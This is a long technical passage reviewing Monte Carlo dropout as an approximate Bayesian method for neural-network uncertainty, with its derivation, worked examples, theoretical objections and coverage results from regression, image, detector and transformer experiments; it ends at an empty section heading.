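Suppose only three networks were possible, with posterior probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and they predicted tumour diameters of 12, 14 and 20 mm. The average prediction, weighted by these probabilities, is 13.4 mm. The epistemic variance is the variance between the networks' predictions, 5.6 mm². If measurement noise adds a variance of 1 mm², the total is 6.6 mm² and the standard deviation is 2.6 mm. More training data would concentrate the posterior on fewer networks and shrink the epistemic variance, but the noise would remain.

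For a real network, the rescaling step requires a sum over all settings of the weights. Even if each weight could take only two values, a million weights would have 2 to the power of 1,000,000 settings. Sampling methods avoid the sum by drawing settings in proportion to their posterior probability, but they are very slow for large networks. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) presents Monte Carlo dropout as a way to avoid this computation.

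Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(ω). It selects the member of a chosen family with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior, which is the average of log(q/posterior) under q. Nobody needs to know the posterior to do this, because the divergence differs only by a constant from

−∫ q(ω) log p(Y | X, ω) dω + KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω))

where X and Y are the training inputs and labels. The first term is small if weights drawn from q fit the training labels, and the second is small if q stays close to the prior.

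### Dropout as a distribution over weights

Gal and Ghahramani chose a family in which each draw from q is a network with some of its units switched off. Each layer has a matrix M of learned weights and a list z of random switches. A switch is 0 with probability p, the dropout rate, and 1 otherwise:

W = M · diag(z)

(Their paper uses p for the probability of keeping a unit, so 1 − p here corresponds to their p.)

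With this family, the two terms of the variational objective become the loss that engineers already minimise when they train with dropout. The first term is an average over all possible masks, meaning all combinations of switches. Dropout training estimates this average by drawing one random mask for each example. If the labels have normal noise with variance 1/τ, the negative log-likelihood is τ/2 times the squared error, plus a constant. The second term becomes weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. With a normal prior of variance 1/l² on each weight, where l is called the prior length scale, the KL term is roughly (1 − p)l²/2 times the sum of the squared entries of M. Dividing everything by τN, where N is the number of training examples, gives

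(1/N) Σₙ ½(yₙ − ŷₙ)² + λ Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ‖², with λ = (1 − p)l² / (2τN)

An engineer who has trained a network with dropout and weight decay has therefore already fitted q, and can obtain uncertainty estimates without retraining.

The weight-decay step relies on an approximation. Each switch is either on or off, so q puts all its probability on separate points, and its KL divergence from a normal prior is infinite. Gal and Ghahramani replace each point with a normal distribution so narrow that a computer would round its samples to the point itself. The infinite term then becomes a large constant that does not affect training. They also assume that each layer has many units. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt et al., 2019) notes that the dropout loss is not strictly a variational objective.

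Gal and Ghahramani derived this result for a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, whose covariance function specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. They wrote the covariance function as an average over infinitely many random hidden units, then kept only K of them to form a layer. Choosing an activation function therefore amounts to choosing a covariance function, and it affects the uncertainty far from the data. They tested this on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Uncertainty grew with distance from the training data when the network used rectified linear units (ReLU), which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, but it stayed bounded with tanh units, whose output levels off.

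### The variance formula

The derivation assumes weight decay and dropout before every weight layer. The average of T passes is the prediction, but the sample variance of the T outputs covers only the epistemic part of the uncertainty, so the user has to add the noise variance 1/τ. For a single numerical answer, the predictive variance is

Var(y) ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ² − ((1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ)²

and rearranging the expression for λ gives the precision:

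τ = (1 − p)l² / (2Nλ)

Suppose five passes give a tumour diameter of 14.2, 15.1, 15.8, 14.6 and 15.3 mm. The prediction is 15.0 mm and the sample variance is 0.31 mm². With a dropout rate of 0.1, a length scale of 1, 1,000 training scans and a weight decay of 0.0001, τ is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so the noise variance, 1/τ, is 0.22 mm². The total variance is 0.53 mm², and two standard deviations either side of the mean give an interval of 13.5 to 16.5 mm.

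The noise variance depends partly on the length scale, which the user has to choose. If the hospital doubled its training data and left the other settings alone, the formula would double the noise variance to 0.44 mm², even though the scanner was no noisier. In practice, the calculation is done in reverse. Gal and Ghahramani set the length scale to 0.01 for most of their datasets, searched for the τ that gave the best likelihood on validation data, and derived the weight decay from it. The formula also gives every patient the same noise variance, so it can't represent a scanner that is less precise for large tumours.

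A classifier has no τ to add, because its probabilities already include the noise in the labels. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) averages the probability over the passes and uses the variance between passes as the epistemic uncertainty. If half the passes give pneumonia a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.5, the average is 0.7 and the variance is 0.04. The total variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability 0.7 is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Disagreement between the passes contributes 0.04 of this, and the remaining 0.17 is the average variance within a pass.

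### A linear example

A model with one layer and no activation function shows what determines the spread. Its output is the sum of the terms wᵢxᵢ, each a weight times an input. Dropout removes each term with probability p, and most software divides the remaining terms by 1 − p to keep the average output the same. The variance over many passes is then

p/(1 − p) · Σᵢ (wᵢxᵢ)²

With terms of 1, 2 and −1 and a dropout rate of 0.1, the variance is 6/9, or 0.67. The three terms have eight possible masks, which produce only five different outputs:

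| Output | Terms removed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2.22 | None, or both 1 and −1 | 73.8% |
| 1.11 | 1, or both 2 and −1 | 9.0% |
| 0 | 2, or all three | 8.2% |
| 3.33 | −1 | 8.1% |
| −1.11 | Both 1 and 2 | 0.9% |

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, but the spread from dropout with a fixed rate need not. The variance formula does not contain the number of training examples, so the same weights would give the same spread whether they came from ten examples or ten million. Ian Osband raised this objection in a 2016 workshop paper.

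A defender could answer that more data might change the weights and reduce the spread that way. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected and extended Osband's calculation by working out which weights training would choose. Their model adds up K weights, with dropout on each, to predict a single number. If all the weights converge to the same value, the variance after training is

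K p(1 − p) ȳ² / (K(1 − p) + p)²

where ȳ is the average of the training values. Neither the number of values nor their noise appears in the formula.

The check used 500 weights and 3,200 training values that averaged 10. The last column of the table below gives the variance of the average of 3,200 such values, which is roughly the variance an exact Bayesian analysis with a very broad prior would give.

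| Dropout rate | Standard deviation of the data | Dropout variance, theory | Dropout variance, measured | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.0003 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.199 | 0.249 | 0.031 |

When the variance of the data rose a hundredfold, the measured dropout variance rose by less than a third. Verdoja and Kyrki attribute the differences between theory and measurement to sampling noise, but they drew a million samples, so slightly unequal weights are a more likely cause. In all four rows, dropout overstates the uncertainty about the average. With only ten training values and a standard deviation of 10, the variance of the average would be 10, but the formula would still give about 0.05. The same dropout rate can therefore greatly overstate uncertainty on one dataset and greatly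 understate it on another.

The variance also grows with the square of the predicted value. Verdoja and Kyrki found the same pattern in larger non-linear networks, especially with dropout just before the last layer, and suggest using dropout only in the inner layers if outputs vary widely. Small changes to the architecture also affect the spread of predictions. When Verdoja and Kyrki trained a network on noisy data with a constant average of 0.5, the spread was the same for every input and grew with the dropout rate. After they gave the last layer a bias (a learned constant added to the output), training set all the weights to zero and the spread disappeared.

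This dependence on size could make the variance misleading after a distribution shift. In the linear example, halving all the inputs cuts the variance to a quarter, from 0.67 to 0.17. If a new scanner produced darker images with smaller pixel values, a network that behaved like the linear model would give lower uncertainty estimates for them, even though it was not trained on such images.

### Learning the dropout rate

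Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept part of the objection. With a fixed dropout rate, a network can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and very small weights cannot fit the data. But the rate, like the weights, is a parameter of the approximate posterior q, so it should adapt to the data and fall towards zero as the amount of data grows.

The simplest way to adapt the rate is to train the network at several rates and keep the one with the highest likelihood on validation data. The number of training runs grows quickly with the number of layers. Trying every combination of five rates across four layers takes 625 runs. Users therefore often try only a few rates, and some choose between them by accuracy. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) reports the highest accuracy for rates between 8% and 18%,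 and uses 12.5%. In the linear example, raising the rate from 8% to 18% multiplies the variance by 2.5, so accuracy is a poor guide to the right amount of uncertainty. The best rate also varies between tasks. In *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019), a rate of 0.1 worked best on CIFAR-10 but badly on ImageNet, where the researchers used 0.05.

Concrete dropout learns the rate during training. For this, the loss has to include a part of the KL term that is constant when the rate is fixed. For a layer with K units, the KL term is, up to a constant,

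(1 − p)l²/2 · ‖M‖² − K·H(p), with H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The entropy H(p) is largest at p = 0.5, so the entropy part of the KL term pulls the dropout rate towards 0.5, more strongly in wide layers. Fitting the labels pulls the rate down, because dropping units makes the predictions noisier. The loss divides the KL term by N, so the pull towards 0.5 weakens as the training set grows.

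Gradient descent also requires the derivative of the loss with respect to p. A mask of zeros and ones has no useful derivative, because a unit is either on or off. Gal and colleagues replace it with a smooth version based on the "concrete" distribution, which gives the method its name. For each unit, they draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute

z̃ = sigmoid( [log(p/(1 − p)) + log(u/(1 − u))] / t )

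"Concrete Dropout" replaces the all-or-nothing choice to drop a unit with z̃ = sigmoid([log(p/(1 − p)) + log(u/(1 − u))]/t), where p is the dropout rate, u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and t is a temperature, set to 0.1 in the paper's code. The sigmoid keeps z̃ between 0 and 1, and the network multiplies the unit's output by 1 − z̃. With p = 0.1, a draw of u = 0.5 gives a z̃ close to 0, which keeps the unit, while u = 0.95 gives 0.999, which drops it. z̃ passes 0.5 at u = 0.9, so about one unit in ten drops out. Because z̃ changes smoothly with p, ordinary training can adjust the dropout rate together with the weights.

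Gal and colleagues tested learned dropout rates on data from a straight line with known noise, using a network with three layers of 1,024 units. With ten data points, the learned rates were close to 0.5. With 10,000 points, they were between 0.2 and 0.4, and the epistemic uncertainty had fallen. On photographs of road scenes, learned rates improved calibration and gave slightly more accurate labels than a hand-tuned rate of 0.2.

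Learned dropout rates alone gave a lower likelihood than hand-tuned dropout on eight of nine small regression datasets. After the researchers refitted the noise precision τ until it converged, learned rates were better on four datasets and worse on five. Learning the dropout rate therefore doesn't remove the need to estimate τ accurately.

These tests show that the spread falls with more data, but not whether it falls at the right speed. The linear example allows a comparison with an exact posterior. Suppose every training example has the same input, so that the terms are always 1, 2 and −1, and the noise variance is 1. If the weights stay fixed and there is no weight penalty, the best dropout rate p solves N/(1 − p)² = log((1 − p)/p). The exact posterior with a flat prior has a variance of 1/N.

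| Training examples | Learned rate | Dropout variance | Exact posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 8.4% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.63% | 0.038 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 0.0003 | 0.10 |

With ten examples, the exact standard deviation is 0.32, but the learned one is only 0.016. Letting the weights adapt or widening the layers delays this collapse, but the variance in this model still eventually falls exponentially instead of in proportion to 1/N. Learning the dropout rate therefore answers Osband's objection that the spread need not shrink, but it can make the spread shrink much too fast.

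### Uncertainty between clusters of data

Foong and colleagues proved that a dropout network with one hidden layer of ReLU units cannot always express more uncertainty between groups of training data than within them. If the network does not apply dropout to its inputs, the variance of its output is a convex function of the input. A hospital might train such a network on patients in their twenties and seventies, then use it for a patient of 50. The network should be less certain about this patient, but if the variance is 0.2 at age 25 and 0.4 at age 75, it can be at most 0.3 at age 50.

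The proof uses the variance formula from the linear example, with hidden units in place of inputs. The variance is p/(1 − p) times the sum of the squared products of each unit's output and its weight. A ReLU unit's output is zero on one side of a boundary and rises linearly on the other. Its square is therefore convex, since it is flat on one side and part of a parabola on the other. A sum of convex functions is also convex, so the variance is convex for any weights, prior or dropout rate.

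Exact Bayesian inference does not always give more uncertainty between clusters, since the exact posterior for a linear model also has a convex variance. Foong and colleagues therefore examined the exact posterior for the same kind of network, with 50 hidden units and two clusters of data. They estimated it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but slow sampling method, and also computed the Gaussian process that the network would become with infinitely many units. Both gave much more uncertainty between the clusters than near them. The dropout network was as certain between the clusters as at the data, so its missing uncertainty came from the dropout approximation, not the underlying model.

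The convexity result applies only to networks with one hidden layer. In the same paper, Foong and colleagues prove that dropout networks with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous mean and variance functions arbitrarily well, again provided that dropout isn't applied to the inputs. But the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. In experiments, they found that similar failures can persist in deeper networks.

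*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) gives a more favourable example for a related approximation, which uses an independent normal distribution for each weight. A network with three hidden layers was clearly more uncertain between two clusters of data than near them, though its uncertainty was lower than with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The example covers one artificial dataset and a method other than dropout, so it doesn't show how often deep dropout networks succeed.

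Applying dropout to the inputs can keep the standard deviation of the predictions large, however many layers the network has and however much data it has seen. Suppose a network has a single input, age, and a dropout rate of 0.1. Age is missing in a tenth of the passes, and in those passes the network produces the same distribution of outputs for every patient. If its average predictions for two patients differ by 10 mm, the mean of those passes must be at least 5 mm from one of the two averages. That patient's standard deviation must then be at least 1.6 mm.

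### Objections to the prior and the posterior

A Bayesian analysis also needs a prior and a posterior that are probability distributions. Variational Gaussian dropout, a variant that multiplies units by normally distributed noise, does not meet this requirement. Its usual prior gives a weight w a density proportional to 1/|w|, which has an infinite integral. Some priors with an infinite integral still lead to a valid posterior, but *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2017) showed that this one generally does not in standard networks.

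Their example is a classifier with one weight, w, and one observation, with input 1 and label 1. Near w = 0, the likelihood is about one half, so the unnormalized posterior density is about 1/(2|w|). Its integral is infinite, so there is no posterior to approximate. The objection does not apply to Monte Carlo dropout as Gal and Ghahramani derived it, because their normal prior has a finite integral.

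Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, criticise Monte Carlo dropout itself. They fitted a curve made of ten components with adjustable weights. Dropout can switch each component on or off, so the approximate posterior q contains only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 curves. The true curve was not among them, so its probability under q was zero. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to q was infinite, compared with between 0.8 and 4.2 for approximations based on normal distributions.

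An approximation with an infinite divergence can still produce useful predictions. A deep ensemble of five networks can, for example, even though it gives zero probability to all but five settings of the weights. Adding the noise variance 1/τ also gives every possible outcome a positive probability density. As Foong and colleagues argue, an approximation usually needs to give predictions like those of the exact posterior, but does not need to match the posterior weight by weight.

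A more serious criticism, from Le Folgoc and colleagues, is that all 1,024 curves come from one fitted set of weights with some set to zero, so their positions don't depend on how precisely the data determine each weight. In an exact posterior, each weight's contribution to the variance depends on its own uncertainty. With dropout, the term of 2 in the linear example contributes four times as much variance as the term of 1, even if the data determine its weight almost exactly. A weight near zero contributes almost nothing, even if the data leave it almost undetermined. A single dropout rate can correct the total variance for one input but not how it is divided among the weights, so the ranking of certain and uncertain cases can still be wrong.

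Le Folgoc and colleagues therefore prefer to regard dropout as a change to the model, in which each weight gets a switch with a fixed prior probability of being on. The method then uses a single best estimate for the weights and draws the switches from their prior, without using the data to update their probabilities. Concrete dropout partly updates these probabilities by learning a rate for each layer, but all the switches in a layer still share that rate.

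### Why a posterior does not guarantee coverage

Even a perfect approximation to the posterior would not guarantee coverage. An exact 90% posterior interval has 90% coverage on average if the true parameters come from the prior and the data come from the assumed model, but its coverage for a particular parameter value can be much lower.

Suppose a quantity has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and a hospital measures it with a noise variance of 1. If the true value is 3, an exact 90% posterior interval based on one measurement contains it only 25% of the time. After 100 measurements, the interval contains it 89% of the time, because the prior then has little effect on the posterior.

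More data does not correct a wrong noise model. If a hospital assumes that diameters vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 1 mm and the true figure is 2 mm, its 90% prediction intervals contain the true diameter only 59% of the time, even if the network's weights are exactly right.

There is little reason to expect a neural network's prior or noise model to be right. Engineers usually choose weight decay for accuracy, and this choice fixes the prior. Gal and Ghahramani state in their appendix that the dropout model "is not calibrated", because its uncertainty depends on the assumed covariance function, as it does in any Gaussian process. They suggest comparing the uncertainty of each new case with the uncertainties on the training set. A standard deviation of 5 is alarming if most training cases fall between 0.2 and 2, but reassuring if most fall between 10 and 15. This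 comparison ranks cases by uncertainty, but it does not show what share of prediction intervals will contain the true answer.

Leaving out the noise term can reduce coverage further. In the example with five passes, two standard deviations of the outputs alone give an interval of ±1.1 mm instead of ±1.5 mm. If the full variance were correct and the outcomes normally distributed, the shorter interval would cover 87% of them instead of 95%. The loss grows as the epistemic part of the variance shrinks. With a very large training set and a well-tuned dropout rate, intervals based only on the spread of the outputs would be close to zero width and miss almost every measured diameter.

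The usual rule of two standard deviations also assumes a roughly normal distribution. In the linear example, the interval from 0.37 to 3.63 contains 91% of the network's own outputs instead of the expected 95%. A user who needs a stated level of coverage therefore has to measure coverage on labelled cases, or use the spread in a nonconformity score and set the width by conformal calibration.

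## Controlled experiments on Monte Carlo dropout

In controlled experiments, Monte Carlo dropout has usually been overconfident, but the size of the error has varied greatly. Intervals meant to cover about 95% of outcomes covered 36% in one test and 100% in another. Much of this variation depends on what the network predicts and on whether the user accounts for measurement noise as well as the spread of the outputs.

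### A gap in the training data

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested whether dropout uncertainty grows where a network has no data. They generated noisy points from a sine wave added to a random parabola, for inputs between −1.3 and 1.3, but left out every point between −0.5 and 0.5. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.15. They compared it with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled with a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

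The researchers repeated the test with 15, 50 and 150 training points. The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network gave narrow intervals near the data and wider ones in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout network's intervals had nearly the same width everywhere. When the researchers raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.2, the dropout intervals widened, but they were still no wider in the gap than near the data. Training from four different random starts changed the fitted curves but not this pattern.

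A two-dimensional version gave the same result. The training data surrounded a circular hole containing ripples that could not be predicted from the data outside. The dropout network's errors in the hole were large, but its variance there was the same as elsewhere. The Gaussian process's variance rose in the hole. The convexity theorem of Foong and colleagues can't explain these failures, because the dropout networks had two hidden layers.

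The intervals did widen in the gap when Djupskås and colleagues pooled the outputs of dropout networks trained from different random starts. The outputs of such networks are similar where the data determine the curve and differ where there are no data. The pooled intervals looked even more like the Bayesian ones when the networks were trained without dropout. The improvement therefore seems to come from the random starts, as in a deep ensemble, and it requires several training runs.

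These networks are tiny, and all the one-dimensional tests used a single dropout rate. The Bayesian network used tanh units instead of ReLU, so part of the difference may come from the model rather than the dropout approximation. Djupskås and colleagues compared the shapes of the intervals but gave no coverage rates. They say that fully rejecting the method would require further experiments.

### Coverage on nine regression datasets

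In *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020) measured coverage on nine public datasets, whose outcomes include house prices, the strength of concrete and quality scores for red wine. The training and test cases came from the same source, so there was no distribution shift. For each dataset, they tried 100 random combinations of network settings and kept the one with the smallest validation error.

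The nominal level was 95%. For dropout, they ran each test case through the network 200 times, discarded the lowest and highest 2.5% of the outputs, and used the remaining range as the interval. They did the same with the outputs of an ensemble of 40 networks. The table gives coverage and average width, where a width of 1 is one standard deviation of the outcomes in the training data.

| Dataset | Dropout | Ensemble | Gaussian process |
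|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 60%, 0.69 | 59%, 0.44 | 98%, 1.87 |
| Concrete | 73%, 1.03 | 59%, 0.48 | 97%, 2.00 |
| Energy | 80%, 0.59 | 87%, 0.24 | 89%, 1.08 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 80%, 1.24 | 67%, 0.55 | 97%, 2.38 |
| Naval propulsion | 92%, 1.16 | 80%, 0.60 | 100%, 0.34 |
| Power plant | 43%, 0.34 | 40%, 0.25 | 96%, 0.98 |
| Protein structure | 38%, 0.91 | 41%, 0.68 | 96%, 3.21 |
| Red wine | 36%, 0.78 | 39%, 0.78 | 95%, 3.16 |
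| Yacht | 39%, 0.54 | 92%, 0.45 | 97%, 1.70 |

Average coverage was 60% for dropout, 63% for the ensemble and 96% for the Gaussian process. Dropout did not reach the nominal level on any dataset.

The dropout intervals appear to leave out observation noise. Kompa and colleagues say coverage reflects both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, but the procedure they describe takes quantiles of the network's outputs without adding the noise term in Gal and Ghahramani's variance formula.

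On the wine data, the Gaussian process covered 95% of the scores with intervals 3.16 wide, which corresponds to errors with a standard deviation of about 0.81. The dropout intervals extended only about 0.39 on either side of the prediction. If the dropout network's errors were normally distributed and as large as those of the Gaussian process, its intervals would cover 37% of the scores, close to the measured 36%.

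The same calculation gives coverage of 50% for the power plant data and 42% for the protein data, where measured coverage was 43% and 38%. Intervals with a suitable noise term would probably have come close to the nominal level on these three datasets. Missing noise could fully account for the average coverage of 60% only if noise made up about 82% of the total variance.

On the yacht data, the ensemble's intervals were built in the same way as the dropout intervals and were narrower, but they covered 92% of the outcomes. The noise in the data must therefore be small, so leaving it out of the intervals can't explain the dropout result. Either the dropout network's predictions were less accurate than the ensemble's, or its intervals were too narrow where its errors were large.

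The choice of settings may also have worsened dropout's results. Gal and Ghahramani chose the noise precision by its likelihood on validation data, which penalises intervals that are too narrow. Kompa and colleagues selected settings by prediction error alone, to test the methods as practitioners typically use them. Their results are good evidence about the raw spread of dropout outputs but weaker evidence about the full method.

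### Rotated and corrupted images

Most early evidence on dropout under distribution shift comes from the experiments in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared seven ways of estimating uncertainty for classifiers. They trained networks on ordinary images and tested them on altered ones. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, each at five levels of intensity.

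Accuracy and calibration worsened as the corruption increased. Temperature scaling worked well on unaltered images, but its calibration error rose steeply under strong corruption, where dropout tended to do better. Ensembles of ten networks were best under strong corruption, and five networks gave most of the benefit. When Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the single and dropout networks, neither accuracy nor calibration improved under medium or strong corruption, so the ensembles' advantage was not simply due to having more weights.

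Kompa and colleagues later turned the saved predictions from these experiments into prediction sets. For each image, they added labels in descending order of probability until the total reached at least 95%. Because both papers use the same predictions, they are not independent evidence about classification, but the second shows how the calibration errors affect coverage. The table gives coverage and the average number of labels per set, with results for altered images averaged over all levels of shift.

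| Images | Dropout | Single network, no dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, unaltered | 99.9%, 1.1 | 99.7%, 1.0 | 99.8%, 1.0 |
| MNIST digits, rotated | 55.2%, 2.3 | 47.2%, 1.7 | 51.6%, 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 98.8%, 1.6 | 96.9%, 1.3 | 99.2%, 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, shifted sideways | 97.0%, 2.1 | 93.0%, 1.5 | 98.1%, 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 88.6%, 2.3 | 82.3%, 1.8 | 91.1%, 2.4 |
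| ImageNet, unaltered | 96.1%, 13.3 | 95.3%, 11.0 | 97.0%, 13.1 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 85.8%, 87.6 | 85.3%, 80.7 | 92.3%, 105.4 |

Dropout sets grew under every shift, but usually too little to keep coverage at 95%. On rotated digits, they doubled in size but missed the true label almost half the time. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, they became more than six times as large, but coverage was still nine points below 95%. A user can therefore treat sudden growth in the sets as a sign that the images have changed.

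The rotated digits are an unusually severe test, because the rotations ranged from 15 to 180 degrees and a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. At 15 degrees, every method still had at least 95% coverage. The sideways shift of the CIFAR-10 images was much milder. Pixels that left one edge reappeared at the other, so the whole object usually remained visible, and dropout coverage stayed at 97%.

Dropout's improvement over a single network also varies. It raised coverage by six points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but by only half a point on corrupted ImageNet photographs, where it also added about seven labels to the average prediction set.

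These figures all come from 2019-era networks, so they can't be assumed to hold for a current classifier. The experiments used a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. Hekler and colleagues found that newer architectures can be underconfident where these were overconfident.

### Traffic scenes in bad weather

Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024) got better results with a newer network in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*. They cropped single objects, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic signs, from photographs taken by vehicles. One set of networks classified the object and another predicted the corners of the box around it. They simulated fog and rain with image filters and also collected real bad-weather photographs, mostly of snow. The table shows the results for ConvNeXt-Tiny, the most robust of the three architectures they tested, with 20 dropout passes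 and an ensemble of five networks. Each cell gives accuracy and expected calibration error (in percentage points).

| Test images | Single network | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 94.8%, 1.1 | 95.4%, 0.8 | 96.1%, 1.1 |
| Real bad weather | 92.8%, 1.0 | 93.6%, 1.5 | 95.7%, 0.8 |
| Simulated light rain | 85.0%, 1.9 | 85.4%, 1.2 | 88.1%, 1.8 |
| Simulated heavy fog | 83.0%, 3.3 | 81.6%, 3.5 | 84.2%, 2.4 |
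| Simulated heavy rain | 72.9%, 3.2 | 69.7%, 2.8 | 77.5%, 1.3 |
| Unusual vehicles and postures | 89.5%, 5.7 | 85.4%, 6.7 | 91.3%, 4.4 |

In heavy rain, the dropout network's accuracy fell by about 26 points, but its calibration error rose by only two points. Its average confidence must therefore have fallen almost as far as its accuracy. This is what a user wants from an uncertainty estimate, but the single network without dropout did nearly as well. Dropout also made classification less accurate in heavy rain and heavy fog.

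Calibration was worst for the unusual objects, which included concrete mixers and people sitting down. The dropout network was still right on 85% of them, about as often as in light rain, but its calibration error was more than five times as large as in light rain. A network's confidence can therefore be unreliable even when its accuracy has fallen only slightly.

The simulated weather may not represent real driving. The training set already contained 1,896 photographs taken in rain, yet the rain filters reduced accuracy far more than real bad weather did. The test photographs of real bad weather were easier in one respect, since they contained only cars and pedestrians.

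Dropout had a clearer advantage over the ensemble in locating objects. Diet and colleagues compared nominal and observed frequencies for the predicted box corners at ten confidence levels. The average gap on ordinary images was 0.17 for dropout and 0.30 for the ensemble. In heavy fog it was 0.24 for dropout and 0.27 for the ensemble, but in heavy rain dropout did slightly worse, at 0.30 against 0.28. Both methods were poorly calibrated throughout. Both estimated uncertainty only from disagreement between outputs, with no separate noise term for the boxes.

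### Detectors shown drawings and tattoos

An object detector has to find every object in a picture as well as classify it. In *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) tested three detectors on COCO-O, a benchmark of familiar objects shown in bad weather or as paintings, cartoons, sketches, tattoos and handmade objects. They measured accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds objects and labels them correctly. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is low when the averaged class probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and higher when they are further from both.

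| Detector with dropout | mAP on ordinary photographs | mAP on tattoos | Change in mAP | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.270 | 0.064 | −76% | +97% |
| YOLOv8x | 0.499 | 0.156 | −69% | +22% |
| RT-DETRx | 0.449 | 0.137 | −69% | +33% |

The two newer detectors, YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx, lost more than two thirds of their accuracy, but their entropy rose only modestly. On sketches, their mAP fell by more than half and their entropy rose by about 12%. Müller and colleagues regard this as a sign of overconfidence.

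That conclusion is plausible but not proven. Faster R-CNN gives class probabilities that add up to 1, while the other two give a separate yes-or-no probability for each class. The researchers therefore had to calculate entropy differently for the two kinds of output, so the percentage increases are not directly comparable. They also did not report calibration error on the altered images.

A detector can also lose accuracy without any change in entropy, because the entropy figures cover only the boxes that pass a confidence threshold. If the detector misses a tattooed dog entirely, it produces no box whose entropy could rise. Dropout can show that a reported object is doubtful, but it gives no direct warning about an object that the detector missed in every pass.

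Müller and colleagues proposed randomly skipping whole blocks of the network instead of single units. Under shift, this method's accuracy and rise in entropy were nearly identical to dropout's, so the weak response is not specific to dropout.

### Transformers and language models

In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) tested dropout on 19 transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The models were small by current standards, with about 4 million to 355 million parameters. Caiado and Hahsler trained each one further on 800 yes-or-no questions and tested it on 200. Half the questions, which they call a memory task, asked whether an answer about a Wikipedia passage was right. The other half, which they call reasoning, asked whether a sentence correctly continued an everyday scene.

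They measured accuracy and its variation over 100 dropout passes, but not calibration or coverage, so their results show how dropout affects predictions but not whether its uncertainty estimates are reliable. With a dropout rate of 0.1, average accuracy on the memory task was 79.2%, compared with 80.4% without dropout. At a rate of 0.6 throughout the network, it fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

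Average accuracy on the reasoning task was between 48% and 51% in every setting, including the one without dropout. The experiment can't support Caiado and Hahsler's conclusion that reasoning withstands dropout better than memory does, because the models were already at chance level without dropout and their accuracy had no room to fall.

Their abstract also states that 53% of the models lost accuracy severely at the rate of 0.1. Ten of the 19 models (53%) scored lower with dropout, but not all of these losses were large. The five largest were 23.8, 15.1, 10.0, 6.2 and 4.4 points, and the other five were no more than 4.4. With only 200 test questions, the smaller losses could be due to chance. ALBERT, which had the second-largest loss, gave varying results even with dropout supposedly off, which suggests that some random element was still active.

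The largest loss is still a reason for caution. Accuracy fell from 73.5% to 49.7% for a version of RoBERTa already specialised in answering questions. Caiado and Hahsler scored each pass separately and averaged the accuracies. Monte Carlo dropout normally averages the probabilities before scoring, which might have recovered some of this loss.

These results can't simply be extended to today's much larger language models. The Bayesian derivation assumes that the network was trained with dropout. Developers of the largest models often don't publish such training details, so outsiders may not know whether the assumption holds. If a model was trained without dropout, switching it on adds noise that the model wasn't trained to handle, and the spread of its outputs has no Bayesian justification.

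Further training with dropout may solve this problem. Müller and colleagues added dropout to already trained detectors. After a little further training, the detectors tolerated dropout rates of no more than about 0.01, but after 20 further epochs, rates of 0.20 became usable. Such training would be expensive for a large language model, and customers who can access the model only through its developer's interface can't retrain it or turn on dropout.

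### Full coverage in a crash simulation

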